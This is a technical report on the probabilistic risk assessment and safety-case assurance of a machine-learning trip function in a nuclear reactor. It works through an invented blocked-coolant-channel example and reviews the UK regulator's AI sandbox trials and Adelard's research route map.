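The simplest version again assumes the failure happens, setting its probability to 1. The NRC counts the failure as not risk-significant if this raises the frequency of core damage by less than 0.000001 per year and the frequency of a large early release by less than 0.0000001 per year. The owner must also show that enough defence in depth and safety margin remain.

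Suppose, pessimistically, that every unprotected blockage counts as core damage. With the ML function out of action, and an operator who misses 5% of the blockages that the temperature trip misses, the increase is:

0.1 × 0.001 × 0.05 = 0.000005 a year

This is five times the limit. The calculation also assumes that the failed ML function does not affect the operator. NRC discusses a similar case, in which new digital alarm panels fail. No protective function is lost, but the operators may not do what they should. The analyst then either assumes that the operators fail or justifies a recalculated error probability. If "no blockage" on the display stops the operator from acting at all, the increase is 0.0001 a year, a hundred times the limit.

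Failure of the ML function is therefore risk-significant in this design. The owner could still satisfy the policy by crediting the temperature trip as the diverse system, so the plant can pass the deterministic assessment but miss its numerical target.

### Event trees

To calculate the frequency of unprotected demands, analysts draw an event tree. It begins with an event and splits at each layer into success and failure branches. The probability of each branch must take account of what has already happened in that sequence. The second branch in the blocked-channel tree therefore uses the probability that the ML function fails on a blockage the temperature trip has missed, rather than the function's pfd.

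The table uses the earlier assumptions that this probability is 20% and that the operator, who depends heavily on the ML display, then fails 52.5% of the time.

| Temperature trip | ML function | Operator | Calculation | Times a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works | | | 0.1 × 0.999 | 0.0999 |
| Fails | Works | | 0.1 × 0.001 × 0.8 | 0.00008 |
| Fails | Fails | Works | 0.1 × 0.001 × 0.2 × 0.475 | 0.0000095 |
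| Fails | Fails | Fails | 0.1 × 0.001 × 0.2 × 0.525 | 0.0000105 |

Only the last sequence is an unprotected demand, and it is 5% above the target. Analysts can change one probability at a time to find out which matters most. Research for ONR on modelling software in probabilistic safety analysis recommends such sensitivity studies for deciding how reliable the software has to be. This suits ML well, because the owner can work out the required reliability before anyone can justify a figure for what the component achieves.

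The starting frequency needs the same care as the branches. If blockages occur only 0.1 times a year because a filter catches most of the debris, that frequency already includes the filter's effect, and the owner cannot claim the filter again as another layer.

### Fault trees

A fault tree works in the opposite direction, from a failure such as "no shutdown order during a blockage" back to its causes. An AND gate means that all the causes below it must occur, and an OR gate means that one is enough. The ML function, the temperature trip and the operator must all fail, so they meet at an AND gate. The ML function has an OR gate below it, with a wrong output, a stopped computer and frozen readings as the causes. The temperature trip has its own OR gate, with a stuck relay and, again, frozen readings.

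The tree is useful because the same cause can appear in several places. Suppose the readings for all three layers pass through one electronic cabinet, which is frozen at plausible values on 0.0002 of demands. This single fault defeats the whole design:

0.1 × 0.0002 = 0.00002 unprotected demands a year

The shared cabinet alone contributes 0.0002 per demand, which is twice the target before any other failure is counted. An analyst who only multiplied the pfds would miss this, because 0.01 for the ML function and 0.001 for the trip give a product of 0.00001. The analyst has to trace the shared causes before multiplying.

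A fault tree cannot do this for difficult demands, because a faint blockage is not a piece of equipment. Analysts can deal with part of the problem by drawing separate trees for different conditions. Suppose the overall pfds stay at 0.001 and 0.01, but both layers do worse during start-up:

| | Full power (80% of blockages) | Start-up (20%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature trip fails | 0.0005 | 0.003 | 0.001 |
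| ML function fails | 0.0025 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| Both fail | 0.00000125 | 0.00012 | 0.000025 |

Joint failures are two and a half times as frequent as the simple product, 0.00001, would suggest, and nearly all of them occur during start-up. The last row is still calculated by multiplying the layers' failure probabilities within each condition, so if some start-up blockages are harder than others for both layers, the true figure is even higher.

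### The beta factor

For common causes that nobody can name in advance, analysts often use the beta-factor model. It assumes that a fixed share of a component's failures, β, affects all the identical copies at once. Suppose two identical relays each fail on 0.001 of demands, and β is 5%:

0.05 × 0.001 + (0.95 × 0.001)² = 0.000051

If the relays were independent, both would fail on one demand in a million, so the model's estimate of joint failure is about 50 times higher. The model is crude but reasonable for relays, because both copies have the same pfd and the common causes are familiar ones such as damp, a bad batch or a technician who makes the same mistake twice. Industries also have decades of failure records from which to estimate β. IEC 61508, the general international standard for electronic safety systems, includes a scoring method that gives hardware a β of up to about 10%.

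The model has no meaningful setting for identical copies of a trained model. They all fail on the same inputs, so β for wrong outputs is simply 100%. For two dissimilar layers, it is unclear which pfd β should multiply. With β at 5%, leaving out separate failures, the choice decides the result:

| β multiplies | Joint failures per demand | Unprotected demands a year | Target of 0.00001 |
|---|---|---|---|
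| The ML function's pfd (0.01) | 0.0005 | 0.00005 | Missed |
| The geometric mean of both pfds (0.0032) | 0.00016 | 0.000016 | Missed |
| The temperature trip's pfd (0.001) | 0.00005 | 0.000005 | Met |

Nobody has failure records for an ML trip alongside a conventional one that could settle this question. Each of the three rows also assumes, without saying so, that the ML function misses a certain share of the blockages that the trip misses. That share is half in the first row and 5% in the last. It is better for an owner to state the share openly and test it.

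### The blocked-channel calculation

With the temperature trip alone, the risk is ten times the target. If the analysis takes no credit for the operator, the ML function must therefore succeed on at least 90% of the blockages on which the trip fails.

| Share of these blockages that the ML function misses | Unprotected demands a year |
|---|---|
| 1%, as independence would imply for a pfd of 0.01 | 0.000001 |
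| 2.5%, as in the start-up example | 0.0000025 |
| 10% | 0.00001 |
| 50% | 0.00005 |
| 100% | 0.0001 |

Every row is compatible with an overall pfd of 0.01 for the ML function. The trip fails on only one blockage in 1,000, so missing all of these would add 0.001 to the ML function's pfd. The owner could test the function on 299 ordinary blockages without a miss, which is enough to support a pfd of 0.01, but the set would contain on average 0.3 blockages on which the trip fails.

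By contrast, 29 failure-free tests are enough at 95% confidence if they all come from the blockages that the temperature trip misses. Selecting these from about 29,000 simulated blockages and running the ML function on them is far less work than proving a very low pfd. It is also the most valuable test the owner can do for this design.

The 29 tests leave no margin, though. If an assessor is 95% sure that the function misses at most 10% of these blockages, and can rule out nothing if that is wrong, the expected share may be as high as:

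0.95 × 0.1 + 0.05 × 1 = 0.145

This is above the 10% that the target allows. More tests would help, as would a credible claim for the operator.

The reason the temperature trip fails also matters. If a relay sticks, the blockage may be ordinary, and the ML function should do about as well as usual. If the fuel overheats before the trip can act, the blockage is fast, and the ML function also has less time. The test set needs both kinds of failure in the right proportion.

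### Limits on what an owner may claim

Some pfds are too small to be credible however they are calculated, so regulators and standards set claim limits. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, report that British assessors commonly accept no pfd below about 0.0001 or 0.00001 for any system, and cite a limit of 0.00001 for common cause faults in the UK's civil nuclear sector. They interpret such limits as a judgement that some doubt about requirements and shared hazards always remains.

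IEC 61508 sets a similar lower limit on the pfd that can be claimed for a single system. For functions that respond to rare demands, the limit is 0.00001, and the strictest level covers pfds from there to 0.0001. The least strict level covers pfds from 0.01 to 0.1, where a modest claim for an ML function would fall.

The blocked-channel design needs fewer than one joint failure in 10,000 demands, so a limit of 0.00001 leaves a factor of ten to spare. If their failures are independent, the two automatic trips already reach that limit, and adding the operator cannot improve the claim. If blockages occurred once a month instead of once in ten years, the same target would require a joint failure probability below 0.00000083. That is lower than the limit allows anyone to claim, however much test evidence they have. The owner would have to prevent blockages or change the plant so that they did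 less damage.

### When one layer may have no design faults

Littlewood and Rushby found a case in which multiplying probabilities is justified without assuming that two layers fail independently. The idea came from Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station. Its primary protection system has about 100,000 lines of code. Nobody thought it plausible to claim that the system was faultless, so it was required to have a probability of failure on demand no worse than 0.001. The secondary system is hard-wired and much simpler. Either system can shut the reactor down. An assessor could not be certain that the secondary system was free of design faults, but might assign a probability to its being so.

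They call a system perfect if it would never fail to do what safety requires, however long it was in use. Minor departures from a detailed specification do not matter. For the blocked channel, let p<sub>A</sub> be the pfd of the ML function and p<sub>B</sub> the probability that the temperature trip is imperfect. p<sub>B</sub> can be understood as the share of imperfect designs among all those the same development process might have produced.

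The proof takes four steps:

1. The protection fails only if both the ML function and the trip fail.
2. The trip can fail only if it is imperfect. To be safe, the method assumes that an imperfect trip fails on every demand that the ML function misses.
3. The probability of failure is therefore at most the probability that the ML function fails and the trip is imperfect.
4. Imperfection belongs to the trip and not to any particular demand. If p<sub>A</sub> is known, learning that the trip has a fault somewhere does not change the chance that the ML function misses the next blockage. The two probabilities can then be multiplied.

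P(both fail) ≤ p<sub>A</sub> × p<sub>B</sub>

This avoids the problem of difficult demands that Eckhardt and Lee identified, because a difficult blockage cannot introduce a fault into a fault-free trip.

The bound is useful in practice for ML because it uses the function's ordinary pfd. The owner can therefore test the function on ordinary blockages and does not need to know how it performs on those that the trip misses.

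### Uncertainty and hardware faults

In practice, nobody knows p<sub>A</sub> or p<sub>B</sub> exactly, and doubts about them can go together. Suppose an assessor thinks that both values are either 0.001 or 0.019, with equal probability, depending on whether the engineers understood how blockages develop. Each average is 0.01, and multiplying the averages gives 0.0001. But the average of the two possible products is:

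(0.001² + 0.019²) / 2 = 0.00018

Littlewood and Rushby deal with this by assigning a probability C to a shared mistake that defeats both systems completely. The assessor then treats the remaining doubts as independent, which gives a bound of roughly C + P<sub>A</sub> × P<sub>B</sub>, where P<sub>A</sub> and P<sub>B</sub> are the assessor's average estimates. They take a value of 0.00001 for C from the claim limits. With a pfd of 0.001 and a probability of imperfection of 0.01, the result is 0.00002, half of which comes from C.

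Littlewood and Povyakalo (2013) offer an alternative that does not require the doubts to be separate. The owner multiplies the claims and adds the doubts. For example, an assessor who is 95% confident that p<sub>A</sub> is below 0.0001 and 90% confident that p<sub>B</sub> is below 0.0001 can be 85% confident that the joint pfd is below 0.00000001. However, this leaves a 15% chance that the claim is wrong, and the method does not estimate how bad the system would then be, so it does not provide the average pfd used in an event tree.

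Littlewood and Rushby leave out random hardware faults. They consider them better understood than design faults and relatively small, and note that the model is easy to extend. For a trip as simple as the one in the example, hardware may be the main cause of failure. A sticking relay has nothing to do with how hard the blockage is, so its probability can simply be added to p<sub>B</sub>, provided that the two layers share no hardware. Suppose the trip's entire pfd of 0.001 comes from such faults, the probability of a design fault is 0.005 and the ML function's pfd is 0.01:

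0.01 × (0.005 + 0.001) + 0.00001 = 0.00007

At 0.1 blockages a year, this gives 0.000007 unprotected demands a year, which meets the target. If the assessor can justify only 0.01 for the design fault, the result rises to 0.000012 a year, which misses the target.

### Objections to the bound

Nobody had experience of estimating a probability of imperfection when Littlewood and Rushby wrote. They suggest that values from 0.01 to 0.0001 are credible for a simple design that engineers have analysed thoroughly, preferably by formal proof. In the example, 0.005 meets the target but 0.01 would not, so a sceptical regulator could ask what record supports the lower value. The claim is also fragile, because one failure in the final tests shows that the trip is imperfect, and the owner then has to replace it entirely.

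In *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues instead consider a simple system that is "quasi-perfect". It need not be completely free of faults, but it still has to be exceptionally good.

The more serious difficulty for the blocked channel is that the trip measures temperature, not blockage. Littlewood and Rushby discuss an Airbus A300 that was stalling in 1997. A monitor treated roll rates above 40 degrees a second as a sign of faulty data and triggered an automatic reset, which temporarily blanked the pilots' main displays. The roll rates were real. The monitor worked as specified, but a high roll rate was a poor sign of faulty data. Littlewood and Rushby conclude that the match between a measured property and the real event varies from demand to demand, so it should be described in terms of reliability rather than perfection.

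If some blockages damage the fuel before the coolant reaches the trip's limit, the trip is certainly imperfect as protection against blockages, so p<sub>B</sub> is 1 and the bound is the ML function's own pfd of 0.01. This gives 0.001 unprotected demands a year. The bound is still correct, but it is useless because it is ten times worse than the known result for the trip alone.

The owner installed the ML function to catch blockages that the temperature trip misses, or to catch them sooner. However, the bound holds only if the trip would catch every blockage in time when its hardware works. If it would, the ML function is mainly a backup for stuck relays, and a second conventional trip would be a simpler one. Otherwise, the owner still has to test the ML function on the blockages that the trip misses.

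The bound fits better where ML controls the plant and a simple monitor protects it. The rate of dangerous failures is at most the rate at which the controller breaks a safety limit, multiplied by the probability that the monitor is imperfect, plus an allowance for shared sensors and other parts. If the fuel-saving controller broke its limit once a year and the monitor had a 0.001 chance of being imperfect, the product would be 0.001 a year. The monitor checks the coolant temperature because the safety limit is set on that temperature, so the measurement matches the hazard much more closely.

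### Counting the needless shutdowns

A calculation that counts only missed blockages makes every extra trip look beneficial. Littlewood and Rushby therefore add the cost of needless actions to the total risk. The risk from a missed blockage is small partly because blockages are rare. But a false alarm can occur at any time, so only a low false-alarm rate or mild consequences can reduce its contribution.

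Suppose the ML function meets its requirement exactly and reduces unprotected demands from 0.0001 to 0.00001 a year. It also shuts the reactor down needlessly three times a year, and cooling fails after 0.00003 of shutdowns:

3 × 0.00003 = 0.00009 cooling failures a year

The function prevents 0.00009 unprotected blockages a year and causes the same number of cooling failures. If the two are equally harmful, the function has no net benefit.

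## Building the safety case

The blocked-channel calculation depends on many pieces of evidence, from circuit drawings to test results on simulated blockages. A regulator who doubts one of them needs to see which conclusions depend on it. The owner therefore has to write down how each piece of evidence supports the claim that the reactor is protected, in enough detail for somebody else to challenge the reasoning.

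### Claims, arguments and evidence

UK nuclear safety cases are usually structured as claims, evidence and arguments. A claim is a statement that can be true or false, such as "either trip can shut the reactor down by itself". Evidence is something a reviewer can inspect, such as the record of a test in which technicians disconnected one trip and triggered the other. An argument is the reasoning for why the evidence, or a set of smaller claims, is enough to justify the claim above it.

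The argument is the easiest part of a safety case to leave out. For example, a test record might show that one trip works when the other is disconnected, but not that it works when the other is connected and sending faulty signals. Anyone who tries to write down why the test is sufficient will notice this gap.

ONR and Environment Agency's *Regulators’ Pioneer Fund (Department for Science, Innovation and Technology)* contains a small example case, which Adelard drew up for a trial in 2023. The top claim is that a system containing AI is acceptably safe, secure and environmentally sound. The case replaces this with the claim that the system meets its requirements. The replacement works only if a system that meets its requirements is acceptable, so the case states this as a side-claim and supports it by arguing that the requirements are sufficiently defined. It then splits the main claim into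 the claims that the system meets its requirements now and that it will still meet them in the future.

The side-claim is the hardest part of the argument to justify when the function uses ML. If the requirement is only to "detect blockages", the function can meet it on every labelled recording and still act too late to prevent fuel damage.

### A compact case for the blocked channel

The top claim for the invented reactor is that blockages to which no layer responds in time occur less than once in 100,000 years. It applies to one fixed model, to stated ranges of power and sensor error, and only to detecting the blockage and ordering the shutdown. The five premises become five claims:

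| Claim | Evidence needed | A reason it might be false |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Engineers have identified every kind of wrong output from the ML function and its effect on the plant | A hazard analysis that starts from fuel damage and covers the display as well as the shutdown order | Operators read a status light that nobody counted as an output |
| 2. When the ML function is wrong, the temperature trip or the operator can still act in time | Circuit analysis, tests with faulty ML signals, and simulator trials with a wrong display | A fast blockage damages the fuel before the coolant reaches the trip's limit |
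| 3. The stated failure probability of each layer is justified and stays valid | Maintenance records, blockage tests, comparisons with a rig, operator trials and a change plan | Real debris moves in a way that the simulator cannot reproduce |
| 4. The ML function and the operator together miss fewer than 10% of the blockages that the trip misses | Tests on exactly those blockages, and a search for shared sensors, cabinets and data | All three layers read the same frozen signal |
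| 5. The layers together meet the target, and needless shutdowns do not cancel the benefit | An event tree, blockage records and a count of false alarms | Blockages become more frequent after a filter change |

Multiplying the figures in the claims gives the target: 0.1 blockages a year × 0.001 × 0.1 = 0.00001 a year. If a reviewer shows that the trip's pfd is 0.002, readers can see from this calculation that the share in claim 4 has to fall from 10% to 5% to meet the target.

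### Production excellence and independent checks

In the UK, the evidence used to justify a computer-based safety system has two parts, production excellence and independent confidence-building measures. Production excellence requires design practice that follows current standards, a modern quality management system, and tests that check every function of the system. If assessors find a weakness, the developers have to compensate for it with further work. The independent confidence-building measures require people outside the development team to examine the finished software completely, preferably with different methods, and to review the developers' tests.

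ONR's 2021 study found that the guidance allows three readings of how the parts combine:

- Each part shows that the system is fit for its purpose, and having two different demonstrations adds confidence.
- Production excellence shows that the system is fit for its purpose, and the independent team concentrates on the weakest places in that demonstration.
- Production excellence shows only that the process and its documents were good, so the independent checks have to show that the system is fit for its purpose.

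Whether production excellence covers only the process matters more for ML than for conventional software. If it does, the whole claim depends on checks of the finished model, which for a trained model are mostly black-box tests.

The production excellence argument is much weaker for a machine learning model because nobody can trace the model's learned parameters back to a design. Reviewers can still check the data, the labels and the training program, but they cannot show that the model learned the intended behaviour. Adelard adds that ML development is often experimental and varies with the algorithm and the data, so a description of good practice may soon be out of date. The requirement to test every function is also hard to interpret when the training data serve as the specification.

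The independent team can still use static analysis, which examines code without running it, to prove that the program never divides by zero or runs out of its allotted memory. But this proof covers the program that runs the model, not what the model has learned, so the blocked-channel software could pass every such check and still miss every blockage during start-up.

For these reasons, Adelard considers it currently infeasible to make an AI component as reliable as conventional software, although an owner may still justify using one on the grounds that it reduces larger risks.

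### Claims about properties instead of techniques

Part of the difficulty predates ML, because standards tend to list techniques for each level of criticality without stating what a technique proves or how much it lowers the pfd. So a developer who cannot apply a listed technique to a trained model cannot tell what the safety case has lost. ONR's study, which Adelard wrote, recommends examining a move from techniques to properties, in which developers would state what each technique demonstrates about the system and give a theory connecting this to the claim they need.

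For the blocked channel, a broad claim that the function is reliable could become several smaller ones:

| Property | How an owner could support it |
|---|---|
| The computer produces an output within one second of receiving the readings | Timing analysis, which is simple if the model always performs the same number of operations |
| The function orders a shutdown whenever one channel is 40 °C hotter than all its neighbours | Formal verification of the model |
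| A thermometer that reads 3 °C low does not hide any of the test blockages | Repeating the tests with altered readings |
| The function misses at most 10% of the blockages that the temperature trip misses | Statistical tests on those blockages |

Only the last property needs a failure probability. If the statistical evidence is weak, the other properties still hold, and a reviewer can see exactly which part of the case has failed.

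The proposal does not supply the missing theories. Nobody can calculate, for example, how much the pfd falls when two people label each recording instead of one. ONR's study reports gaps in the theory and evidence as well as in the wording of the guidance. A technique may also improve systems on average without improving a particular one, so the owner still has to measure the result.

Adelard's route map applies the same idea to published AI principles, such as transparency and human oversight, which come with little advice on how to apply them. It proposes research to turn each principle into claims and sub-claims and find where vendors' evidence falls short. For the blocked channel, "human oversight" might become "an operator who sees 'no blockage' during a real blockage still shuts the reactor down within three minutes". Simulator trials can refute that claim but not the principle itself.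 Adelard warns that principles can conflict and that satisfying all of them would not guarantee a safe system.

### Assurance 2.0

Bloomfield and Rushby set out a stricter way of building these arguments, called Assurance 2.0, in a 2020 manifesto and later papers. They restrict arguments to five kinds of step, each with a side-claim that has to be true for the step to work:

| Step | Use in the blocked-channel case | Side-claim |
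|---|---|---|
| Concretion, which makes a vague claim precise | "Adequately protected" becomes "fewer than 0.00001 unprotected demands a year" | This figure represents adequate protection |
| Substitution, which replaces one claim with another | A result for simulated blockages stands in for a result for real ones | The simulator reproduces everything to which the function responds |
| Decomposition, which splits a claim into parts | Separate claims for full power, reduced power and start-up | The reactor has no other operating conditions |
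| Calculation | Multiplying the failure probabilities along the event tree | Each probability allows for the failures before it |
| Evidence incorporation, which connects a claim to evidence | A test log supports the claim that the function passed 29 tests | The log is accurate and concerns the installed version |

The steps have to be deductive, meaning that the upper claim must be true if the lower claims and the side-claim are true. Many safety cases use looser steps, in which the lower claims only make the upper one plausible and the author can leave any doubt unstated. Under Assurance 2.0, the author has to state that doubt as a side-claim or record it as a remaining doubt. A deductive argument can still have a false premise. For example, the decomposition into three power ranges is wrong if the reactor also runs in a rare maintenance mode.

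Bloomfield and Rushby also separate what evidence measures from what the safety case author wants to conclude from it. A log records that the function passed 29 tests. The useful claim, that the function misses few blockages in the plant, needs a further argument.

The evidence should also help distinguish whether the claim is true or false. One way to judge this is to divide the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. As an example with invented probabilities, suppose a good function misses 2% of the blockages that the temperature trip misses, a bad one misses 20%, and an assessor initially considers the function equally likely to be good or bad.

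| Evidence | Probability with the good function | Probability with the bad function | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| An audit finds the development records in order | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.5 |
| The function passes 29 ordinary blockages | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1 |
| The function passes 29 blockages that the trip misses | 0.56 | 0.0015 | 360 |

The second row assumes that both functions have a pfd of 0.01 on ordinary blockages, which is possible because the trip misses so few of them. Passing those tests then gives no information about which function the owner has. The audit raises the assessor's confidence in the good function only from 50% to 60%, while the tests in the last row raise it to 99.7%. Authors can often expose weak evidence without putting numbers on every item, by asking whether a bad function would have produced the same document.

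A defeater is a reason why a claim, a step in the argument or a piece of evidence may be wrong. Reviewers attach it to the specific part of the case it challenges. The author then has to refute it with further argument and evidence, change the case, or accept it as a remaining doubt and explain why the risk is tolerable. Refuted defeaters stay in the case so that later reviewers can see which objections the author considered.

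A reviewer can go further and build a counter-case, a full argument for the opposite claim. In the blocked-channel design, the reviewer might argue that the ML function misses too many of the relevant blockages and cite a run in which it missed 60 of 300. The owner could reply that the operator catches enough of the 60, but would need trials to support this. If most of the 60 occurred during start-up, the owner could also restrict the ML function to higher power and provide other protection for start-up. Either response would require new evidence or a change to the plant, not just new wording in the safety case.

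Bloomfield and Rushby want a safety case's argument to be indefeasible, meaning that no credible new information would change the decision. Someone has to judge when the case has reached that point, which is especially hard for an ML component because the next untested input could provide such information.

### What AMLAS and SACE add

Assurance 2.0 governs the reasoning in a safety case but doesn't specify the work engineers need to do. Two methods from the University of York set out that work. One of them, AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), covers an ML component in six stages: scoping, safety requirements, data, training, verification and deployment. Each stage produces documents and a template for part of the argument.

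AMLAS starts from a safety requirement already assigned to the component. For the blocked channel, the component might be required to miss at most 10% of the blockages that the temperature trip misses. The team turns this into requirements for performance and for robustness, for example to thermometers that read 3 °C low. It then specifies relevant, complete, accurate and balanced data, which should reveal the lack of start-up recordings before training. The developers do not see the data used for verification.

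SACE (Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments) covers the whole system in eight stages. It starts with the operating context and hazardous scenarios, then covers the safe operating concept, requirements, design, hazardous failures, operation outside the intended context, and verification. A team can use SACE for the system and AMLAS for the ML components within it.

| Method | What it produces | What it leaves to the user |
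|---|---|---|
| Assurance 2.0 | An argument with explicit steps, side-claims and defeaters | The engineering work, the evidence and the decision that no serious doubt remains |
| AMLAS | Requirements, data records, test results and an argument for one ML component | The plant-level requirement, the acceptance thresholds and the proof that the tests represent real use |
| SACE | A system-level argument, from operating context to verification | The choice of analysis methods, the acceptable risk and detailed assurance of ML components |

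The methods can be used together, since a reviewer can attach defeaters to an argument built from the AMLAS templates. None of them produces a pfd. A team could complete all six AMLAS stages for the blocked channel and still have no way to show that its simulated blockages resemble real ones.

### The 2023 trial: plant inspection and a robotic glovebox

A regulatory sandbox lets companies and regulators discuss a realistic design before anyone applies to use it. ONR and the Environment Agency ran the first sandbox in the nuclear industry, with two uses of AI. For each use, Adelard prepared a mock case, and specialists then examined four topics in detail. The two sets of topics were very different, which suggests that a single template would not suit both uses.

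The inspection system would help find defects in important structures before those structures fail. Human inspectors, supported by modelling, detect about 90% of defects. In the most cautious architecture, the ML output goes to a panel of experts, who also see the ordinary inspection reports and make the decision. In less cautious architectures, the ML system makes decisions that people can review, or monitors the structure continuously and decides without review.

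The participants could argue for using ML in an advisory role, starting with equipment of little safety significance. They could not establish how cautious the ML output is, because the output mixes uncertainty in the model with uncertainty in its inputs. They also thought the system would be difficult to train to notice a failed camera or lamp, and recommended conventional protection against such failures. ONR considered it difficult to use ML as the main argument for structures of the highest safety significance.

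The glovebox is a sealed enclosure in which technicians handle highly radioactive material by hand. Robot arms would take over the work, either under remote control with an AI that resists dangerous movements, or autonomously with a person supervising from a distance. The UK Atomic Energy Authority and other organisations contributed to the trial.

The group judged that nobody could put a reliability figure on the AI component, and feared that such a figure would encourage the wrong behaviour. Where the consequences are significant, the report recommends assigning the component a failure probability of 1. The argument for autonomous operation therefore relied on the enclosure, which would have to withstand every force a faulty arm could exert. Conventional software could also check each movement before the arm carries it out.

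Engineers can calculate the strength of an enclosure without knowing anything about the model, but this argument has its own defeaters. The arms may hold tools, and a sharp tool can pierce a window with far less force than a blunt arm. A stronger wall also would not prevent the robot from changing the form of the material or introducing a moderator, a possibility raised in one workshop note. A moderator is a substance that slows neutrons and can help start a chain reaction.

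The glovebox approach, which assumes that the machine learning function fails, does not work for the blocked channel because the temperature trip alone does not meet the target. The approach is suitable only when the rest of the plant is sufficient without that function.

### The 2026 trial: welds and radioactive waste

The sandbox that ONR reported in April 2026 used three main claims, much like those of the 2023 mock case: the requirements are sufficiently defined, the system meets them initially, and it will continue to meet them. Each ML model learned from labelled examples, performed one task and stayed fixed after training.

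| Application | Architecture | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Finding defects in X-ray images of welds | One ML component finds defects, another decides whether they need action, and a radiographer reviews the actionable ones and a sample of the cleared images | Detect 90% of actionable defects, with 95% confidence |
| Measuring how runny waste sludge is | ML tracks the shape of falling sludge on video, established formulas infer its strength, and a person decides how far to fill the container | Characterise at least two of every three drops correctly |
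| Sorting waste items | ML identifies particular items, and a conventional gamma detector checks their radioactivity | Keep the manual record of no wrongly sorted items while working faster |

The weld target shows that participants had become more willing to use numbers than in 2023. The target is modest, since finding 29 actionable defects without a miss would support it, but it applies to the whole chain. If the first component finds 90% of the actionable defects and the second recognises 90% of those, the pair finds only 81%.

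The weld developers trained and tested their models only on images of defects. Such a test cannot measure false alarms, and a component that called every weld defective would find every defect. The sample check is also a weak defence against misses. If the ML clears two defective welds and the radiographer rechecks 5% of the cleared images, the chance of finding at least one of them is about 10%.

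In the waste-sorting design, the gamma detector provides a conventional layer of protection. However, it checks the items that the ML has identified, and ML detection was only about 80% accurate. A full safety case would have to show what happens to the items that the ML misses. The sludge developers had not yet collected their training data, so they could argue for an advisory role but had no evidence of performance.

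ONR found no fundamental reason why these concepts would be incompatible with existing regulation, but left open whether a detailed design would meet the safety requirements. In some of the applications, ML played only a small part, and other steps partly limited the effect of its failures. In its announcement, ONR goes further and states that the project demonstrated that a wider range of AI uses can be pursued safely. Workshops on mock cases cannot demonstrate this, because nobody had to produce the evidence a real case would need.

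### Do safety cases encourage people to see what they want?

Nancy Leveson, who developed STPA, argued in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) that safety cases invite confirmation bias, because people who set out to show a system is safe look for supporting evidence and overlook contrary evidence. She wanted analysts to try to show that the system is unsafe, as they do in a hazard analysis.

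The best-known example is the Nimrod, a British military aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review (2009) found that the people who prepared its safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway, because the type had flown for 30 years, and had missed the fire hazard. But Haddon-Cave concluded that a competent safety case would have prevented the accident, and he recommended better ones, to be called "risk cases". The accident supports Leveson's diagnosis but doesn't show that regulators should abandon safety cases.

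Assurance 2.0 uses defeaters and counter-cases to give doubt a formal place in the argument. They help only if somebody raises serious ones, and an author who has to list ten defeaters can choose ten that are easy to refute. In 2006, Greenwell, Knight and colleagues catalogued recurring fallacies in real safety arguments, which shows that poor reasoning survives into finished cases. Their catalogue does not compare safety cases with other methods, so it does not show whether defeaters reduce poor reasoning.

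Trial cases may be open to the same bias. One stated aim of the 2026 sandbox was to accelerate the use of ML, and nearly everyone involved had an interest in finding a way to use it. The Civil Aviation Authority had told the organisers of the 2023 trial to expect many applications to fail, because many had failed in its own sandboxes. As one safeguard, ONR will have a separate team assess any real application.

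The owner of the blocked-channel reactor could do something similar by giving a second team its own budget, access to the rig and the task of building the counter-case. That team would succeed by finding blockages that all three layers miss. If it searched seriously and found none, that would be much stronger evidence than the same result from the developers, who had a strong incentive to stop looking.

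## Standards, skills, test facilities and data that are needed

To search for blockages that all three layers miss, a second team needs a rig for creating blockages, recordings from real plants, access to the developers' training data and people who understand both reactors and ML. The regulator needs assessors who can judge the result, and everyone involved needs an agreed standard for what counts as good work. Much of this does not exist yet, and a single owner could hardly build it all for one reactor.

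### Adelard's route map

Adelard's 2026 route map is a programme of research and deployment for the UK's civil nuclear industry. It sorts uses of ML into four stages, mainly by how well the surrounding plant can limit the harm from a wrong output.

| Stage | Typical use | What the owner has to show |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Minimal safety risk | Predicting maintenance, grouping alarms, a chat assistant for designers | ML failures cannot interfere with the safety functions |
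| 2. Safety-related risk that the plant can bound | Control within hard limits, or an ML trip with a conventional or human backup | Guards, monitors or the backup intervene successfully, and the ML component is reliable enough to be useful |
| 3. Safety-related risk that is hard to bound | An autonomous system with a safe state, in which a decision tree can veto a neural network | The consequences are low enough to tolerate failures that nobody detects |
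| 4. Safety-critical risk, with constraints on the ML | Functions whose failure significantly affects safety | The benefits justify the remaining risk, and the risk is ALARP |

A system's stage depends on how much the safety case relies on the ML component, as well as on the equipment around it. The blocked-channel function has a conventional temperature trip as backup, as a stage 2 system would, but that trip does not meet the target alone, so the design belongs nearer to stage 4. The same ML function would fit stage 2 in a reactor where the temperature trip met the target alone.

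Adelard wants owners to deploy the simpler and less critical systems first, but wants researchers to work on all four stages at once, because questions about data, hazard analysis and human factors recur in each. The research has three overlapping phases:

- Phase 1 (one to two years) identifies the gaps. Researchers study hazard analysis, monitors, diversity and human factors, while ONR finds out which uses the industry wants.
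- Phase 2 (one to five years) deals with the first deployments. ONR updates its safety assessment principles and accepts the first ML components in low-integrity applications, and engineers try the new analysis techniques on real systems.
- Phase 3 (three to ten years) extends this to complex and critical systems, for example in control rooms, at a larger scale and lower cost.

Adelard judges that the nuclear industry is still in the early stages of phase 1. Factors that could delay it later include a shortage of experts, accidents elsewhere that reduce confidence in AI, and the cost of assuring ML compared with conventional technology. An owner might be able to justify an ML trip but still find a second conventional trip cheaper.

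The route map ends with eleven recommendations, most of them for research. They cover the five premises of the blocked-channel argument unevenly:

| Part of the argument | Adelard's recommendations |
|---|---|
| Groundwork for all premises | Survey the uses that companies plan, agree assurance principles for the UK industry, and try techniques on systems with limited control before tackling full autonomy |
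| Identifying failures | Compile a broad list of AI pathologies and guidewords |
| Catching failures | Establish what monitors of autonomous systems must do, how operators can detect ML errors without relying on explanations alone, what "explainability" means in nuclear operations, and which skills and attitudes operators need |
| Showing reliability and keeping the claim valid | Study the risks from system changes, the long-term risks from training data, and the limits of testing and alternatives to it |
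| Independence between layers, and the combined result | None of the eleven |

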